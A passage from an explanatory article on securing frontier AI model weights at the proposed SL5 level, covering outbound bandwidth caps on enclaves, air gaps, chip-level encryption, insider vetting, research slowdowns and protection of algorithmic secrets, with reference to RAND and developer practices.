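Physical theft avoids the cap. Someone who reaches the machines can copy a terabyte to a portable drive in under an hour, or carry away the disks. Encryption is the main defence, and Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chips to hold the keys and decrypt the weights only inside the chip, so that the host computer never handles the unencrypted weights. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't fully provide this, because part of their protection depends on the host computer's processor, and manufacturers don't promise protection against physical attacks. These features must be designed into a chip before production, so a developer that wants them in 2029 has to start negotiating years ahead.

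### Why the design suits internal research

Thiergart and colleagues designed the network mainly for a developer whose AI models carry out most of its research. They expect such models to become more valuable for internal research than for the answers the company sells. Using models this way helps security because most of what they write never has to leave the enclave.

Suppose the models in an enclave produce a million tokens a second, but 99 per cent of these are reasoning and failed attempts that nobody outside needs. If software discards them before transfer, the remaining 10,000 tokens a second need only 320 kilobits a second. Stealing the full terabyte at that rate would take 289 days, compared with three days for the public service. The developer could reduce the flow further by exporting only a plan for each experiment and having a weaker model outside the enclave work out the details,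 which is one of the draft's suggestions.

Meeting the SL4 example would require a much stricter limit of 50 gigabytes a year, which is about 400 tokens, or 300 words, a second. That is roughly as much as 70 people can read at once. It might be enough for a team that reads summaries, but not for thousands of automated experiments that each need a stream of new code.

Data that gets through an enclave's outbound cap is still on the SL5 network, which has no outside connection, so a thief has to cross a second boundary to get it out. A public service sends the model's answers directly to strangers on the internet. A rival can also collect millions of ordinary answers and train its own model to imitate them, which an outbound limit high enough to serve customers doesn't prevent.

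Isolation on this scale would also stop outside safety evaluators from reaching the model over the internet. AISI or Irregular would have to send staff into a Red Zone or test a copy of the model somewhere with weaker protection.

### What developers do now

Developers publish few details of how they protect weights, reasonably, because a full description would help a thief. In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, Anthropic announced that it was limiting outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights. The SL5 draft uses the same principle, but Anthropic gave no figure for the limit, and it designed those safeguards mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers. By 2026 it was also blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, though some route out has to remain because its models serve customers.

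The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI kept some of its proprietary technology on offline computers and required approval for internet connections. After the package-server break-in a year later, OpenAI's redesign bans indirect routes to the internet for high-risk work. This ban is closer to the SL5 draft's approach, though OpenAI described the change as a response to its agents, not as a plan to protect weights.

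Developers commit to less security than either design in their safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* compares two of these frameworks. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 recommended only SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, a level that would leave the model exposed to criminal syndicates and insiders. OpenAI's version 2 committed the company to no concrete security measures for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

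Both frameworks date from early 2025, so the comparison shows where the companies stood then. Google DeepMind published a third version of its framework that September. The comparison also covers only what the companies promised, and a company may protect its weights better than that. But Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, gives two reasons to expect companies to spend too little on security. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or tampers with its model, and it falls behind its competitors if it alone pays for strong security.

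### Models on disconnected government networks

Some large models already run without the internet. In May 2024 Microsoft said it had installed GPT-4 on an isolated network for American intelligence agencies. The model could read their files but did not learn from them, so that one user's secrets could not appear in another's answers. In January 2025 OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, announced that they would put one of OpenAI's reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer for national security research on a classified network.

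These are good conditions for an output limit. The users are a fairly small group of vetted people who already work in guarded buildings, and the model doesn't have to serve the public. The operator can install a finished model once and replace it occasionally, so the system is much easier to isolate than a research cluster, which changes constantly.

The announcements describe where the models run but give no results from anyone who tried to steal the weights, so they don't show that the weights are safe there. Malware has infected classified networks before, including once when it reached US Central Command's systems on a USB drive. Each installation also creates another copy of the weights to guard. A thief will choose the least protected copy, so the security at Los Alamos does little to protect a model's weights if an ordinary data centre also holds a copy to serve customers.

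Nevo argues that no existing facility can both make full use of the most advanced models and defend them against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. If he is right, government networks offer useful experience, but none is yet a complete example of SL5.

### Slower research and distributed training

The most obvious objection to these rules is that they would slow research. Today a researcher can inspect a model's weights with a few lines of code, see the result and try something else. In a weight enclave, every version of the code needs tests and a signature. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals give full access to the weights, so even SL3 would rule out many current ways of working.

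Thiergart and colleagues partly address this by dividing the network. Work that doesn't touch the weights can use code that hasn't had a full human review, as long as the code runs in a confined environment. This helps with research that tests ideas on small models, but not with research on the large model itself. Much safety research is of the second kind, because understanding what a model has learned often requires looking at its weights.

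Nevo instead proposes preparing for SL5 without adopting it yet. He argues that developing the tools gives the United States the option to use them and doesn't in itself slow anything down. This is a good reason to start preparing. But preparing doesn't reduce how much the controls will hinder research once a developer activates them, and competition will give every company a reason to delay activating them.

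The rule of one facility per enclave also complicates training. Developers may want to spread a training run over several data centres because a single site may not have enough power. The sites must then keep exchanging weight updates, and a full set of updates can be as large as the weights themselves. At 1 megabit a second, each exchange of a terabyte would take 93 days.

As a speculative example, the draft suggests that sites using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, could train separately and exchange updates once a day on encrypted disks. A courier who delivers a terabyte each day carries as much data as a cable running at about 93 megabits a second. That is enough capacity, but the long gaps between exchanges are a problem. The draft accepts that geographically distributed training may prove infeasible under its rule, and invites evidence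 that could change the rule.

### An untested cost

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would require tens of billions of dollars. He says no facility of this kind exists, so the actual cost is unknown and his estimate could be far off. He proposes that the government own the facilities and companies help to run them, as with the American national laboratories.

In reply, he proposes building in stages. The government would begin with a feasibility study and then pay for small pilot facilities that run finished models but don't train new ones. In an emergency, a pilot could also house a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. It would also provide the missing evidence on output limits. Operators could cap output for six months and count how often the cap stopped researchers, while hired attackers tried to get the weights out.

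The drawback is that a pilot that opened in 2027 might not yield results until 2028, when the SL5 Task Force wants developers to be nearly ready. Developers must order buildings and chips years ahead, so they would probably have to commit to some before the results came in.

### Secrets that people can remember

An output cap does not protect small secrets. A 10-kilobyte file describing a better training method would cross a 1-megabit-per-second connection in less than a tenth of a second, and a researcher could also explain the method in conversation. A rival with enough computing power might use the method to train an equally capable model without stealing any weights.

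*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts the five levels to protecting the methods and know-how that improve AI systems, and lists 44 routes of attack on them. This knowledge is scattered through code, documents, messages and people's memories, so a developer can't put it all on one machine and guard that machine.

Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, where each person learns only the secrets their work requires. For example, a training method might depend on one technique for preparing data and another for adjusting the model. If separate teams hold the two techniques, someone who bribes a member of one team gets only half the method. But a researcher who knows only half is less likely to notice how to improve the whole.

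The lower levels require little more than good corporate security and sharing secrets only with people who need them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the upper two levels to require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Researchers used to changing employers and discussing ideas with colleagues elsewhere might refuse to work under these conditions. The study leaves each developer to decide which secrets justify them. That seems right, because a method that competitors will discover within months isn't worth much secrecy.

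The SL5 draft protects research methods as well as weights, but puts a stronger boundary around the weights. Research code can sit on the wider SL5 network, where more people and programs can read it. The air gap keeps the code off the internet but doesn't stop employees from reaching it.

### The design against the four routes of compromise

The SL5 design is strongest against attacks over a live network connection. An untargeted worm on the internet would have no way in, and an intruder who did get in would face both the cap and the outer air gap. The remaining danger is a connection that nobody has listed, like the consultant's line into Davis-Besse's corporate network. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided how to separate the power, cooling and fire systems that several Red Zones may share. They require tests of whether data can get out, but let each developer decide how often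 to run them. RAND recommends software at SL4 that tests continuously for ways out, which would find an unlisted connection sooner than infrequent tests would.

Removable media become more important, because they carry everything that is too large for the cap. A thief could use a disk approved for moving a model between enclaves to steal the model, and the cap can't prevent someone from taking the disk. The draft therefore relies on two-person approval and encryption. Two authorised people must approve an operation on the weights, and at least one must hold the highest clearance. If only the chips at the destination have the key, someone who steals the disk can't decrypt the weights.

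Encryption doesn't make the contents of incoming disks safe. The disks could still carry malware like that which has crossed air gaps on USB drives. The rule that enclaves run only signed programs would block most of it, but not code that exploits a flaw in the software that reads the disk. Malware designed for sabotage, like Stuxnet, wouldn't need to send any data out of the network.

The draft controls software and updates more strictly inside the enclaves than outside them. Inside, protection depends mainly on testing software before it is signed, because a signature alone would not stop an attacker who takes over a supplier's release system and gets malicious code signed. Thorough testing is feasible because an enclave runs little software. The wider SL5 network needs many more packages for research, and someone could bring in a malicious one. It could damage experiments or spread through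 a shared package server, but it couldn't send anything to its author over the internet.

Employees and contractors are the hardest to guard against. At least two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone, and anyone without the top clearance, including a vendor's engineer, needs an escort throughout. These rules should stop an engineer from casually connecting an infected laptop, and they make theft by one person much harder. They are weaker against two people working together or a spy who has passed the checks. The draft calls for rechecking the most trusted staff every 13 months, but it expresses doubt that a private company can vet people well enough against this attacker. It suggests that developers may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers.
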